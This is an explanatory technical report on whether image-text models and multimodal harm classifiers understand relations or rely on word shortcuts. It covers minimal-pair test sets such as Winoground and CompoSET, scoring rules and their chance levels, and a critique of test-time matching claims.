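# Testing whether image-and-text classifiers understand relations or rely on word shortcuts: minimal pairs and their use on harm classifiers

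## What the tests are meant to find out

An image-text model takes an image and a text and returns a score, a label or an answer about the two together. Photo search can rely on such models, as can the software that online platforms use to flag posts that break their rules. A model may base its output on how the things in the picture relate to each other and to the words, or only on which things and words are present and how often they appear together. Both methods give the same answer on most inputs, so researchers have built tests to tell them apart.

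The sentences "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree" show the difference. They come from *Winoground* (2022), a test set of images and captions by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues. Both sentences use the same seven words, and a photograph that fits either one contains a tree and a shopping cart, so a list of the objects in each picture would be the same. The pictures differ in which object holds the other, and a person sees that at a glance.

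### From an image and a text to a score

Image-text models differ in when the image and the text meet. In a dual encoder they meet at the very end. One network turns the image into a vector (a long list of numbers), and a second network turns the text into a vector of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

s(I, T) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the vector for image I and v is the vector for text T, and a higher score means a better match. The best-known dual encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million images with accompanying texts. For each training batch, the model computes the similarity of every image to every text, and the training procedure adjusts both networks to raise the scores of true pairs and lower those of mismatched pairs.

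Neither network has access to the other's input, so the image network must put into its vector whatever any caption might later depend on, including the fact that the tree is inside the cart and not the other way round. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, stress that the image and caption are compared only through this one cosine, with no step that matches "tree" to one region of the picture and "cart" to another. In return, a dual encoder saves computation, because a search engine can compute its image vectors once and keep them.

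A fusion model combines the image and the text before it produces a score. Some fusion models process pieces of the image and words of the text together as one sequence. Others first process the image and the text separately, then connect them by cross-attention, which lets each word use information from particular parts of the image. BLIP, which uses cross-attention, outputs two numbers, one for "match" and one for "no match", and a standard formula converts them into the probability that the caption fits the image.

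A generative vision-language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that also reads images and answers in text. To get a score out of one, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, turn the caption into a question. For the caption "the moon is over the cow", the model receives the picture together with the question whether the figure shows this, and the score is the probability of the answer "Yes". Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, gives a version that weighs "yes" against "no" alone. If z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two words, then

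s(I, T) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Models differ in how fully they combine an image with its text. In many generative models, the image comes before the question and each item in the sequence can draw only on earlier items, so the question cannot change how the model processes the image. Lin and colleagues found that letting the image and question influence each other worked better.

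*Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of some 26,000 papers, found that the use of dual encoders was declining slightly, probably because work has moved towards generative models. But Miranda and colleagues point out that generative models such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL get their image-reading part from dual encoders.

A classifier also compares the score with a threshold and returns one label above it and another below. A harm classifier labels content as violating a policy or not, and this report concerns those that take an image with text. For example, Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision is a generative model that Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned to judge conversations containing an image. It takes a numbered list of forbidden categories and the conversation, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories. Picking the likelier of those two words amounts to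 a threshold of one half. If a classifier's threshold is adjustable, its operator can move it to miss less harm but raise more false alarms, or the reverse. But no threshold can separate two inputs that get the same score, which makes the tree and shopping cart example a practical problem.

### Which things are there, and how they relate

Compositional reasoning means working out the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement. For images with text, that includes telling apart two combinations of the same elements arranged differently. Much of this reasoning depends on binding, which means assigning each property or role to the right object.

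*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the notion exact by describing a scene with two lists. The feature code F has a 1 for every feature present somewhere in the scene and a 0 for every absent one. The object code O does the same for objects, which are particular combinations of features. Suppose one picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and another shows a blue cube and a red sphere. Over the features red, blue, cube and sphere, both pictures have F = (1, 1, 1, 1). Over the objects red cube, blue cube, red sphere and blue sphere, the first picture has O = (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second has O = (0, 1, 1, 0). O determines F, but scenes with the same F can have different object codes.

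The binding information in a model's internal representation Z is then I(O; Z), the number of bits by which Z reduces uncertainty about which objects (O) are present. Some of those bits may come from features (F) alone, since a scene with nothing red in it cannot contain a red cube. To exclude them, Huang and colleagues also define a conditional version, I(O; Z | F), which counts only what Z adds once the features are known. A representation that recorded every feature perfectly and nothing else would score zero on this version.

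A model must bind each object to its role, just as it must bind each colour to its object. The word "in" has two roles, the container and its contents, and "chasing" has the chaser and the chased. A model with weak binding may detect a dog, a cat and a chase but not which animal is chasing the other.

A model shows bag-of-words behaviour when it treats a text as an unordered set of words. If a dual encoder's text vector depends only on which words occur, the two captions about the tree and the cart have the same vector v, so s(I, T₁) = s(I, T₂) for every image I, however good the image network is.

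Real text encoders receive the words in order, so the two vectors differ somewhat. "Bag of words" describes how such a model behaves, not what its design permits. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) extends the description to images and states it as an approximate equality. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, the right caption and the one with the colours swapped get nearly the same similarity score, and CLIP often picks the wrong one. A model that bound each colour to its shape would score the right caption higher.

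What such a model has learned is co-occurrence, which is a fact about a body of data: horses and grass often appear in the same photographs and in the same captions. A relation is a fact about one scene, in which this horse is eating that grass. Knowledge of co-occurrence is useful, and people rely on it too. It just has no bearing on whether "the horse is eating the grass" or "the grass is eating the horse" describes the picture at hand. (It may favour the first sentence as the likelier thing to say, but it would do so for any picture.)

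The problem has persisted through several generations of models. *CompoSET* (2026) found that 22 dual encoders scored at or below chance on tightly controlled pairs, despite their high scores on earlier tests. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri and Campbell, 2026) describes persistent failures of vision-language models on scenes with several objects, including on tasks that people find easy.

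### Why high accuracy leaves the question open

A model can reach 95% accuracy on thousands of new examples without having learned what its makers wanted, because those examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share their regularities. A shortcut is a cue that lets a model answer correctly on the usual data without the ability the test is meant to measure.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned the positions.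 Three rules fit the original data equally well: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). No number of extra pictures of the same sort could have revealed which rule the network used.

A short inequality covers the general case. Let f be the intended rule and g a shortcut. Their accuracies on a set of data can differ by at most the share of examples on which they give different answers:

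|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f ≠ g)

If the intended rule is always right and the shortcut agrees with it on 98% of examples, the shortcut scores 98%. Only the remaining 2% of examples can tell the two apart, and they have little effect on the average over the whole set.

Classifiers also learn shortcuts outside toy cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe one that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Using more data does not reliably prevent this, because larger datasets contain systematic regularities of their own.

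For image-text models, the most direct evidence comes from Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*. They used two standard retrieval tests, COCO with 5,000 images and Flickr30k with 1,000, in which a model has to match images to captions and captions to images. In some runs they shuffled the words of every caption, turning a sentence about grass eating a horse into "eating the grass horse the". In others they cut every image into strips or nine patches and shuffled those. Most models' scores fell only slightly.

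That result shows that the retrieval tests barely require models to use word order, not that the models ignore it. If only one image among thousands contains a horse, a fence and a red bucket, a model can find it from the nouns alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that training has the same gap. CLIP is trained on retrieval, and a random batch seldom contains a caption with the same words as the right one in a different order, so a model can do nearly as well without learning to tell the two apart.

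### Pairs that differ in one respect

The remedy is to test classifiers on cases where the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. A minimal pair is two examples that differ in one controlled respect and have different correct answers. The two captions about the tree and the cart, each with its own photograph, are a minimal pair. The captions use the same words and the photographs show the same kinds of object, but the relation between the objects differs, which changes the correct match.

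Testing with minimal pairs is older than image-text models. In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed testing AI programs on such pairs, now known as Winograd schemas. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, defines them as pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguity that is resolved in opposite ways.

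Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that, in a pair of sentences that differ by one word, any clue outside that word points to the same answer in both, so it must be wrong for one of them. A program that always picks the nearest noun therefore gets exactly half the sentences right. Likewise, a model that favours the caption about a tree in a cart whatever the photograph gets one photograph right and the other wrong.

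By 2019 language models were scoring above 90% on Winograd schemas, but Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped create the challenge, concluded that solving the schemas did not prove common sense. A minimal pair rules out only the cues its makers held constant, so a model may still rely on others. Consistent failure on sound pairs is therefore good evidence that a model does not use the relation being tested, while success is weaker evidence that it does.

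### Where the relation carries the harm

This problem is serious for harm classifiers because text and an image that are each harmless alone can be harmful together. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) give the example of the sentence "love the way you smell today", which is kind over a picture of roses but insulting over a picture of a skunk. A classifier that sees only the text must give both versions the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

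A classifier needs both the image and the text here, but having both doesn't guarantee that it uses the relation between them. It might have learned from its training data that skunks together with words about smell usually mean mockery. That rule gets the skunk and the roses right, but it fails on the same skunk with the words "skunks have a very particular smell", which is just a remark about skunks. The rule doesn't capture the fact that the skunk stands for the person addressed as "you" only in the insult.

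Current safety classifiers are supposed to handle such combinations. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists Llama Guard 4, a successor to Meta's earlier model, among the classifiers for mixed text and images. *Omni-UBench* (2026) instructs such models to look for risks within each input and for implicit risks that arise between inputs. This instruction sets a goal, but a high average score on ordinary harmful content cannot show that a classifier meets it, for the same reasons as in the case of stars and moons.

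Some errors on combined content come from ambiguity in the input. Chi and colleagues mention the question "how do I buy this" alongside a picture of several objects. Whether the request is safe depends on which object the user means, and the picture and words may not make that clear. If they don't, even a classifier with perfect binding would have to guess, so a wrong label is not evidence of a shortcut.

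## Building pairs that only the relation can settle

The tree and the shopping cart form one item of Winoground, whose design many later tests have copied. In each item, the model has to match two images, I₁ and I₂, with two captions, T₁ and T₂. Thrush and colleagues accepted an item only if its writer preferred the matched pairs, I₁ with T₁ and I₂ with T₂, to the crossed ones, and if the two captions contained the same words, or the same parts of words, in a different order. A short proof shows that this second condition defeats any model that ignores word order.

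### Why a scorer blind to word order must fail

Suppose a model treats a caption as a bag of words. Because T₁ and T₂ contain the same words, they get the same score for every image I:

s(I, T₁) = s(I, T₂)

To choose the right caption for both images, the model needs

s(I₁, T₁) > s(I₁, T₂) and s(I₂, T₂) > s(I₂, T₁)

Both inequalities are false, because in each the two sides are equal. To choose the right image for both captions, it needs

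s(I₁, T₁) > s(I₂, T₁) and s(I₂, T₂) > s(I₁, T₂)

Replacing T₂ with T₁ doesn't change any score, so the last inequality becomes s(I₂, T₁) > s(I₁, T₁), which contradicts the one before it. The model ranks the two images the same way for both captions, so it picks the right image for at most one caption.

The argument holds for any image network, training data or model size, if ties count as failures. A model that broke ties between captions at random would get both choices right a quarter of the time.

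The proof does not cover a few Winoground items. "Watching the present" and "presenting the watch" contain the same word parts but not the same whole words, so a model that only counts whole words can tell them apart. Thrush and colleagues count these items among the least compositional in the set. Their claim that bag-of-words models cannot do well on Winoground is true of the set as a whole but not of these items.

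The proof also covers only the text. An image network can also ignore arrangement, registering a tree and a cart but not which one holds the other. By the same reasoning, it would fail on any item whose two images contain exactly the same things. But Winoground does not require its paired images to contain the same things. If one photograph showed a garden centre and the other a riverbank, a model that was somewhat sensitive to word order might match them to their captions by the setting, without recognising which object is inside the other.

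### Four experts and a photo library

Four people with experience in vision-and-language research and computational linguistics made Winoground by hand. They thought up captions while searching the collection of the photo agency Getty Images, which they had a licence to use. Winoground has 400 items, with 800 images and 800 captions in total.

Thrush and colleagues sorted the items by which words change places in the captions. In 141 items, noun phrases change places, as in "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". They call these object swaps, although the swap changes the relation between the objects in the scene. Their 233 relation swaps exchange verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs, so that "painting the white wall red" becomes "painting the red wall white". The other 26 items involve both kinds of word, as in "it's a fire truck" and "it's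 a truck fire". These groups contain 70 finer tags, some of which apply to only one item, so a model's score on a single tag can be based on very few items.

Other tags describe the images. One marks 24 items where the answer depends on a non-literal or preferred reading. For example, all ten crowd workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures, although the experts had agreed that it suited one better. The rules allow this because they require only that one caption be preferred, not that the other be false. Another tag marks 31 items where both photographs come from the same series and usually show the same people against a similar background. These items come closest to removing the setting as a clue, and models did worst on them.

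Winoground's four experts left out swaps of gender, race or ethnicity because they would have had to guess the identity of the people in the photographs. That makes the dataset a poor source of ready-made items for testing hate classifiers, since much hateful content depends on which group a message is about.

### What each design can rule out

Winoground's two-by-two design needs a second image for every item, and many tests do without one. To see what they lose, consider a model that never relates the image to the text. Its score is a plain sum,

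s(I, T) = a(I) + b(T)

where a(I) might reflect how sharp the picture is and b(T) how natural the sentence sounds.

If a test shows one image with two captions, a(I) is the same for both, so the model picks the caption with the higher b(T). It is right whenever the true caption sounds more natural. If a test shows one caption with two images, b(T) is the same for both, so the model picks the image with the higher a(I). For instance, it might always score a real photograph above a generated picture. In the two-by-two design, choosing the right caption for both images would require b(T₁) > b(T₂) and b(T₂) > b(T₁), which is impossible. Choosing the right image for both captions would require the same contradiction in a(I).

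One-image tests are still common because, as Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) point out in *BiVLC*, wrong captions are much easier to collect than wrong images. A rule or a language model can generate thousands of wrong captions. ARO, the word-order test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, has more than 50,000 cases, and a later set, SugarCrepe, has about 7,500. Such tests can catch a model that prefers the wrong caption. But each case has only one image, so they cannot show whether the model would notice if the image showed the other arrangement. A test with one caption and two images checks that, but not whether the model can tell two captions apart.

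Miranda and colleagues turned SugarCrepe into a two-by-two test by adding images for the wrong captions. An image generator produced four pictures for each one, and annotators picked the best or rejected all four, which left 5,382 items. Annotators then compared the old and new images with the original caption, and the researchers dropped any item whose new image fitted that caption at least as well as the old one. This left 2,933 items, 61% fewer than in SugarCrepe.

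In these items, a person wrote the caption for the original photograph, while AI models produced the other image and its caption. A model could therefore get every item right without looking at the content, by matching the human caption with the photograph and the AI caption with the AI image. The two-by-two design cannot remove this shortcut, because it depends on the combination of image and text and cannot be written as a sum of the form a(I) + b(T). Miranda and colleagues gave all captions the same capitalisation and punctuation to make the shortcut harder to use, and their experiments showed that telling synthetic material from natural was not enough to do well.

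*NaturalBench* (2024) adapts the two-by-two design to generative models, which can answer questions directly. Each item has two images and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each image. In the yes-or-no version, the answer to one question is "yes" for the first image and "no" for the second, and the other question has the opposite answers. A model that always answers "yes", ignores the images, or ignores the questions gets only two of the four image-question combinations right.

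To find similar photographs with little effort, its makers searched existing collections for pairs that the models CLIP and BLIP-2 matched to the wrong captions. The first collection gave about 2,000 pairs, but annotators discarded around 800 because one caption fitted both images. The makers then had ChatGPT write questions from each pair's captions to tell the two apart. Two annotators answered each question, and the makers kept only those on which both agreed. Together with a second collection of photographs, this process produced 7,600 combinations of an image and an English question.

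NaturalBench has less control over the words, because the two questions need not share their vocabulary. The skills it tests include counting and logic as well as relations. Some questions may depend only on whether a thing is present, which a bag-of-words model can often work out. NaturalBench is therefore a good test of whether a model uses the picture, but a weaker test of whether it understands relations. Because NaturalBench chose its pairs from the mistakes of CLIP and BLIP-2, low scores from those and closely related models partly reflect the selection.

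### Swapping and modifying

Test makers must also decide how the second scene should differ from the first. *CompoSET* uses two kinds of edit. A modify edit changes one property to a new value, so that a red tin becomes a blue tin. A swap edit exchanges a property or role between two things already in the scene, so that a red tin next to a blue bottle becomes a blue tin next to a red bottle.

A modify edit usually leaves a clue. If nothing else in the scene is blue, a model can match the word "blue" in the caption to some blue in the picture without knowing that the tin is blue. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, the edit changes the feature code F, which lists the features present anywhere in the scene. F may stay the same if the scene contains other red and blue objects, but nothing guarantees that it does.

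A swap does guarantee it. Red, blue, the tin and the bottle all appear in both pictures and both captions, so F is identical and only the object code O has changed, as with the red cube and the blue sphere. Checking for presence gives the same result every time. The same holds when a dog chasing a cat becomes a cat chasing a dog. (*CompoSET* describes a bag-of-words matcher as scoring at chance on swaps, but by the proof above it scores zero unless it breaks ties at random.)

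Swaps alone can mislead. A model may fail the tin-and-bottle swap because it doesn't detect the tin. A modify edit to the same tin in the same scene is a useful control. If the model detects the change when the tin turns from red to blue but not when the tin and the bottle trade colours, the problem is more likely to be binding.

*ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,000 items built only from colour swaps, with captions such as "someone holding a yellow umbrella wearing a white dress". Image generators produced the pictures, but they often put colours on the wrong objects, which is the error the set tests for. Annotators therefore had to choose among several attempts and discard an item if none was right.

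A set like this is easy to interpret, because people rarely disagree about which object is yellow. It is also narrow, with no items about who does what to whom. Because a colour word often stands directly before its noun, a model could do well by treating "yellow umbrella" as a unit, without working out the rest of the sentence. Burapacheep and colleagues avoided harder cases such as "The key to the shed is blue", which contains the words "the shed is blue" but doesn't mean that.

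### Changing one thing in a picture

Captions are easy to control because they consist of separate words. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Similarity for Vision-Language Foundation Models*, point out that images have no such units, so it is hard to define the smallest meaningful change. They settled for a rough rule that something in the foreground changes while the scene and background stay the same. Many of the image pairs in their test set, EqBen, show two moments from the same video.

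*CompoSET* controls its images more tightly by editing them. A text model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) described a scene with many objects, and an image model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) drew it. The text model then compared the drawing with the description, corrected the description where they differed, and proposed edits to individual objects. For each edit, the image model received the original picture with instructions to make only that change. Finally, the text model wrote a short, a medium and a long caption for each picture, keeping the edited phrase the same at every length.

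One of the researchers reviewed every result. An edit passed only if it had the right number of the named objects, no other object had moved or vanished, the picture matched the caption, and it was clear which object the caption meant. The reviewer discarded 511 of 2,287 attempts, or 22.4%. Edits that remove an object failed most often, at 41%. The finished set has 1,776 instances from 80 scenes, or about 22 per scene, so researchers can tell a difficult scene from a difficult kind of edit.

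The instances cover 12 types of modify edit and four types of swap. Swaps make up only 350 of the 1,776 instances, about a fifth: 104 of colour, 101 of material, 100 of position and 45 of role. Role swaps are scarce because they need at least two people or animals in the scene, and many scenes have one or none.

To measure how much the images in each pair differ, the researchers shrank them to the same size, blurred them slightly and counted the pixels whose colour had changed noticeably. On average, 8% had changed. The figure was about 97% for Winoground and similar for *BiVLC* and *ColorSwap*, which also pair images that were found or generated separately.

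Pixel counts exaggerate this contrast, because moving a camera slightly would change most of the pixels in a detailed photograph without changing what it shows. The researchers therefore also compared the images using CLIP's similarity measure. In *CompoSET*, the two images of a pair were more similar than images of unrelated scenes by 0.38 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In Winoground the gap was only 0.17. By this measure too, the two photographs in a Winoground item have much less in common, so their settings can provide more clues.

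The control is weakest for the relations that matter most here. Edits to roles, poses and actions changed between 21% and 31% of pixels, because the image model had to redraw bodies and points of contact. A separate check of 300 pairs found only two unintended changes, but it relied on another AI model to flag suspicious cases for a person to review. Nobody measured whether a second reviewer would have made the same decisions.

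### Natural, controlled or numerous

Test makers want thousands of realistic pairs, each differing in only one respect. Real photographs seldom come in such pairs, so test makers who want to control the images usually have to generate or edit them and then have people check the results.

In *VisMin*, Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) tried to keep everyday scenes by editing photographs from the COCO collection. For example, an image model would replace the dog on a couch with a doll. This worked for objects and their properties, but for counts and positions they had to generate both pictures. An automatic filter removed 75% of the generated images. Only 26% of the rest passed the first human check, and those that failed mainly looked unnatural. Three more checks had pass rates of 80%, 84% and 95%. If each rate applies to what the previous step let through, about 4 in 100 images survived.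 Two years later, *CompoSET* kept 78 in 100 attempts. The two projects checked for different things, but better image generators probably account for much of the gap.

*Auto-Comp* (2026) takes automation furthest. It starts from captions with a known structure, so a program can generate the wrong ones. For a scene with N objects, one of its methods combines the objects' names and properties in every possible way, which gives N²ᴺ − 1 wrong captions, or 15 for two objects and 728 for three. But all of these captions are paired with the same image, and they cannot replace a second image in which the other arrangement is true.

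| Test set | Items | Source of the images | Do both images share a scene? | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, by Thrush and colleagues | 400 | Photographs | Rarely | Experts wrote every item |
| ColorSwap, by Burapacheep and colleagues | 1,000 | Generated | No | Annotators chose the images |
| *CompoSET* | 1,776 | Generated, then edited | Yes | One reviewer for every item |
| VisMin, by Awal and colleagues | 2,084 | Edited photographs and generated images | Yes | Four checks by crowd workers |
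| BiVLC, by Miranda and colleagues | 2,933 | One photograph, one generated image | No | Two rounds by annotators |
| EqBen, by Wang and colleagues | About 250,000 | Video frames, computer graphics and generated images | Roughly | Only for images from a generator |

EqBen is by far the largest of these sets, but it trades control for size. For one group of videos, EqBen kept two frames as a pair only if at least two of three recorded relations between the objects had changed, to avoid near-duplicates. A model can then match the frames to their captions by noticing either change. Winoground has the most natural photographs, but the setting can differ between an item's two photographs, and experts took a long time to make its 400 items. Even *CompoSET* has only 45 role swaps for testing who does what to whom, so anyone who needs several hundred will have to make most of them.

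## Scoring a pair, and what chance means

For an item with two images and two captions, an image-text model produces four scores. The score of the first image with the second caption, s(I₁, T₂), is written s₁₂, and the other three are named the same way. The correct pairings have scores s₁₁ and s₂₂, and the wrong ones have scores s₁₂ and s₂₁. Researchers use several rules to turn these four scores into a pass or a fail, and the same scores can put a model below chance under one rule and well above it under another.

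### Text score, image score and group score

Most two-by-two tests use the three rules that Thrush and colleagues set for Winoground. A model passes an item on the text score if it picks the right caption for both images (s₁₁ > s₁₂ and s₂₂ > s₂₁), on the image score if it picks the right image for both captions (s₁₁ > s₂₁ and s₂₂ > s₁₂), and on the group score if all four inequalities hold. The rules give no partial credit because earlier research on Winograd schemas had found that marking the two sentences of a pair separately makes programs look better than they are.

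Suppose a model gives its four scores at random, so that every ordering is equally likely. The text score requires two correct comparisons, each between a separate pair of scores. The model gets each one right half the time, so it passes 1/4 of items. The same is true of the image score. Chance on the group score is 1/6, which *CompoSET* derives by counting orderings. A model passes the group score exactly when both right combinations score higher than both wrong ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings. Chance is higher than the 1/16 you would get by multiplying the text and image chances, because both use the same four numbers and a model that passes one is more likely to pass the other.

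### Image effect, caption effect and interaction

Any four scores can be split into four parts:

s₁₁ = m + a + b + d
s₁₂ = m + a − b − d
s₂₁ = m − a + b − d
s₂₂ = m − a − b + d

Here m is the mean of the four scores. The image effect a is positive if the first image scores higher than the second on average, whatever the caption. The caption effect b does the same for the captions. The interaction d is what the right combinations gain and the wrong ones lose:

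a = (s₁₁ + s₁₂ − s₂₁ − s₂₂) / 4
b = (s₁₁ + s₂₁ − s₁₂ − s₂₂) / 4
d = (s₁₁ + s₂₂ − s₁₂ − s₂₁) / 4

Only d depends on how image and text go together. If a model's score is the sum of an image part and a text part, d = 0 on every item.

With this split, s₁₁ − s₁₂ = 2(d + b) and s₂₂ − s₂₁ = 2(d − b). A model passes the text score when both differences are positive, which means d > |b|. By the same steps, it passes the image score when d > |a|.

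Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) proposed a looser rule, the group match, in *Test-Time Matching*. A model passes if the correct pairing has a higher total score than the swapped one, s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁, which is the same as d > 0. Since there are two pairings, a random guesser passes half the time.

| Rule | The model passes if | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | d > \|b\| | 1/4 |
| Image score | d > \|a\| | 1/4 |
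| Group score | d > \|a\| and d > \|b\| | 1/6 |
| Group match | d > 0 | 1/2 |

Take a model that gives these scores:

| | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| I₁ | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| I₂ | 0.24 | 0.29 |

It picks T₂ for both images and I₁ for both captions, so it fails the text, image and group scores. But the right combinations add up to 0.61 and the wrong ones to 0.57, so it passes the group match. The split gives a = 0.03, b = −0.015 and d = 0.01. The model responds to the combination of image and caption, because I₁ leads I₂ by 0.08 with its own caption, T₁, and by only 0.04 with T₂. But it scores I₁ so much higher overall that this response never changes which image it picks.

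### How a model can score below chance

If a model's scores are random, a, b and d are equally likely to be the largest in size, and the largest is as likely to be positive as negative. The chance that d is the largest and positive is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, as before. This chance level assumes that image effects, caption effects and interactions are typically about the same size.

Real models have no reason to meet that assumption. Suppose a model has no idea which combination is right, so that d is positive on half the items and negative on the other half, but its image effects are typically three times as large as its interactions. If a and d are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected image score is

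(1/π) × arctan(1/3) ≈ 10%

This is far below 25%, though the model isn't biased toward wrong answers. It mostly picks the same image for both captions, which always fails the pair.

Large image effects would explain why every model that Thrush and colleagues tested on Winoground had a lower image score than text score, a pattern they noticed but could not account for. CLIP's image score was 10.5% and its text score was 30.75%. The two captions in a Winoground pair share their words, which keeps caption effects small, but the two photographs can differ in almost everything. In *CompoSET*, the two images are nearly identical, and all 22 dual encoders had a higher image score than text score.

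A caption effect can also push scores towards zero. What's Up, a test by Kamath, Hessel and Chang, uses photographs of two objects in different positions. *CompoSET* reports that CLIP picked the right caption 92.2% of the time when that caption contained "on" and 22.3% when it contained "under". For "left of" and "right of", the figures were 90.7% and 11.2%. Across all prepositions, CLIP chose correctly about 51% of the time, but its group score was 1.2%.

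If a model ignored the picture, its two rates would add up to 100%, because favouring "on" would raise its rate for "on" and lower its rate for "under" by the same amount. CLIP's rates for left and right add up to 101.9%, but its rates for "on" and "under" add up to 114.5%, so it does pick up something about which object is on top. Zhu and colleagues found the same difference in group match. CLIP's group match was 78.64% on the on-under items and 40.78% on one set of left-right items, although its group scores were similarly low, at 3.88% and 0%. With only about 100 items in each set, the 40.78% could still be the result of guessing.

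This casts doubt on the interpretation in *CompoSET* that colour-swap scores far below 16.7% are a sign that dual encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours. Small interactions of either sign would produce the same scores. A real preference for wrong answers would give a group match clearly below 50%. Another sign would be both wrong combinations beating both right ones more often than the reverse.

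Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, removed the image effect directly. They took the average of an item's two caption vectors and removed from each image vector the part that points in that direction. Each image's two scores then add up to zero, so neither image has a higher average. The order of the captions for each image stays the same, and the group score becomes equal to the original text score. On Winoground this raised one CLIP model's group score from 9% to 31%, and five CLIP and SigLIP models gained between 21 and 27 points. (SigLIP is another family of dual encoders.)

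They also found that about 60% of failures on the image score had a positive d, meaning that the model favoured the correct pairing but the image effect was too large. Chance could account for much of that share. A model that favoured pairings at random and had an image score of 10% would have a positive d on 50% of items. It would pass 10% of items and fail the other 40% that had a positive d, which would make up 44% of its failures.

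### What group match reveals and what it assumes

Zhu and colleagues compared the two rules on Winoground. For the generative models, SmolVLM and GPT-4.1, they used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score.

| | Group score | Group match |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.67% | 50% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 7.25% | 61.75% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% |
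| People | 85.5% | Not reported |

CLIP and SigLIP are below chance on the group score but above chance under the new rule, so the group score missed some real sensitivity. However, most of the increase comes from the rule change itself, which triples the score expected from random guessing. SigLIP-B16's 67% is about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the higher figures also count as group scores, because a procedure they call SimpleMatch converts group matches into group scores. For each item, SimpleMatch picks the pairing with the higher total, then trains the model on the chosen pairings until it reproduces them by a clear margin. If the model can memorise the items, it then satisfies all four inequalities, and so passes the group score, on exactly those items where the chosen pairing was right. Its group score after training therefore equals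 its group match before training. The same procedure would raise a random guesser's group score from 1/6 to 1/2 without teaching it anything about pictures.

Their second procedure, test-time matching, tries to improve the model's choices as well:

1. The current model scores every item, and the procedure picks the pairing with the higher total.
2. The gap between the two totals, which equals 4|d|, serves as a measure of confidence.
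3. The procedure keeps the items whose gap reaches a threshold, usually 15% to 30% of them at first, and treats the chosen pairings as correct.
4. It trains the model on those pairings.
5. It lowers the threshold and repeats the process, until more than 90% of the items are included.

The high starting threshold matters because the model's most confident choices are the most likely to be right. When Zhu and colleagues started with a low threshold and raised it, the model fitted its own mistakes in the first round and did not improve. When they started high and lowered the threshold, SigLIP-B16's score rose from 67% to 72.5% on Winoground and from 88% to 94.25% on ColorSwap.

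Gains also appeared where group match offers no advantage. In the version of What's Up with one image and four captions per item, a CLIP model rose from 30.58% to 56.8% on one of the two sets. The largest change was on the left-right items, where CLIP's group match went from 40.78% to 95.87%. All these items depend on the same two words, so a model that learns any consistent link between "left" and one of the arrangements will get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on whether the first confident choices are mostly right. Zhu and colleagues say that the method needs no outside supervision, but in some cases, including the two-by-two What's Up sets, they chose a starting threshold because it gave better results, which requires knowing the right answers.

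The ICLR 2026 version of *Test-Time Matching* calls GPT-4.1's result the first to surpass estimated human performance on Winoground. The comparison mixes two scoring rules, because GPT-4.1's 91.38% is a group match and the human figure of 85.5% is a group score. When both are measured by group score, GPT-4.1 is about 16 points behind. Anyone who passes the group score on an item also passes the group match, so the human group match is at least 85.5% and probably higher. The people also judged one image with one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues expected that people would do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together.

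A more practical objection is that group match relies on knowing that the four scores belong together and that each image goes with exactly one of the two captions. A search engine has to rank images for one caption at a time, so a large enough image effect will put the wrong image first even when d is large and positive. A harm classifier usually receives a single post, with no paired post for comparison.

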